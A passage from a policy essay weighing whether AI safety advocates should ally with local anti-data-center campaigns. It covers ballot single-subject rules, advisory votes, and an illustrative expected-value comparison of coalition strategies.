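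Ballot measures have a separate problem, because many states, including California, limit an initiative to a single subject. Courts differ in how strictly they apply this rule, but a strict court could decide that land use and AI testing are two subjects and throw out the whole measure. Residents who had spent months collecting signatures against a data center would then lose their vote because of the AI testing clause their allies wanted. For an ordinary ordinance, drafters could reduce the danger by stating that the rest should stand if a court strikes down one part.

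Even a valid clause banning "untested" models might have no effect, because AI companies test their major models before release and nearly all of them would be allowed. An effective clause would need to specify who does the testing, what they test for and what counts as failure. Few counties have anyone who could write or enforce such a standard.

The politics are slightly more promising, because limits on data centers did so well with voters in November that a popular ban could probably pass with an unfamiliar clause in it. But the proposal relies on people not thinking much about the clause until later. If a developer found out that safety advocates had slipped it in, the developer could tell voters that outsiders with strange beliefs were using their town. Residents would then have to defend a clause they hadn't asked for.

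A separate advisory question on the same ballot would be better where state law allows one. Voters could say whether the government should require independent tests of the most powerful AI models. The question would have no legal force, so companies would have less to challenge, and it couldn't endanger the data center ban. It would also give safety advocates evidence they badly need, because officials could compare the same town's votes on AI models and data centers.

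### A worked comparison

A simple calculation helps show when a joint bill is worth the trouble. Let *p* be the chance that an AI law passes, and *q* the chance that a passed law contains a useful safety rule. The chance of getting a useful safety law is then *p* × *q*. The numbers below are invented.

| Strategy | *p* | *q* | Chance of a law with a useful safety rule | Chance of a law without one |
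|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety advocates act alone | 10% | 80% | 8% | 2% |
| Coalition that usually trades the rule away | 30% | 20% | 6% | 24% |
| Coalition that protects the rule better | 30% | 40% | 12% | 18% |

In this example the coalition triples the chance that a law passes, so safety advocates would do better alone only if *q* fell below about 27%, a third of its original value.

The best evidence on *p* is that Congress responds to anger about data centers much faster than to worries about AI models. In September 2026, while AI regulation was stalled, the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3 (Hale, *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*, 2026). CBS News' *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs* (2026) notes that lawmakers were under growing pressure over the data center boom. Geoffrey Lorenz found that committees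 favor bills with varied supporters, which also suggests that a coalition would raise *p*. The 99 to 1 vote is weaker evidence because it concerned blocking a law.

The same House vote is discouraging evidence about *q*. The bill that passed so easily is about who pays for the power grid, which has no bearing on what models companies train. Only one of the Moratorium Act's eight conditions deals directly with catastrophic risk. The Pro-Human AI Declaration is more encouraging because unions and churches accepted strong safety principles when a safety group organized the drafting. But they didn't have to give up anything in exchange, as they might when negotiating a bill.

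The calculation also has to account for reputation. Suppose safety advocates will fight for one more bill later, and it has a 20% chance of becoming a useful safety law if their reputation is intact. If they act alone both times, they can expect 0.08 + 0.20 = 0.28 useful laws. If joining the better coalition hurts their reputation and lowers the later chance to 17%, they can expect 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29, so the alliance is slightly better. If the later chance falls to 15%, the total is 0.27 and acting alone is better.

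There is hardly any direct evidence of how large this cost is. Andy Masley has good reasons to expect false claims to damage trust, and critics did use Humans First's funding against it, but nobody has measured whether either made a later safety bill less likely to pass. An alliance could even improve a later bill's chances, if partners who kept their word in one campaign were more willing to help in the next. A joint letter would probably change those chances very little in either direction, while a shared organization could change them a lot.

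A law without a useful safety rule may also be worse than no law. It could override state laws, as the Great American AI Act would have done, and the politicians who passed it might feel they had dealt with the subject. The better coalition in the table has an 18% chance of producing a law without a useful rule, compared with 2% for safety advocates alone.

The coalition could reduce that danger by refusing to support any version without the safety rule. Suppose this halves *p* to 15% but doubles *q* to 80%. The chance of a useful law is still 12%, and the chance of a law without a useful rule falls from 18% to 3%. Safety advocates should prefer this. Their partners would give up half their chance of passing anything, so they would probably agree only if safety advocates promised to hold out for the partners' demands too.
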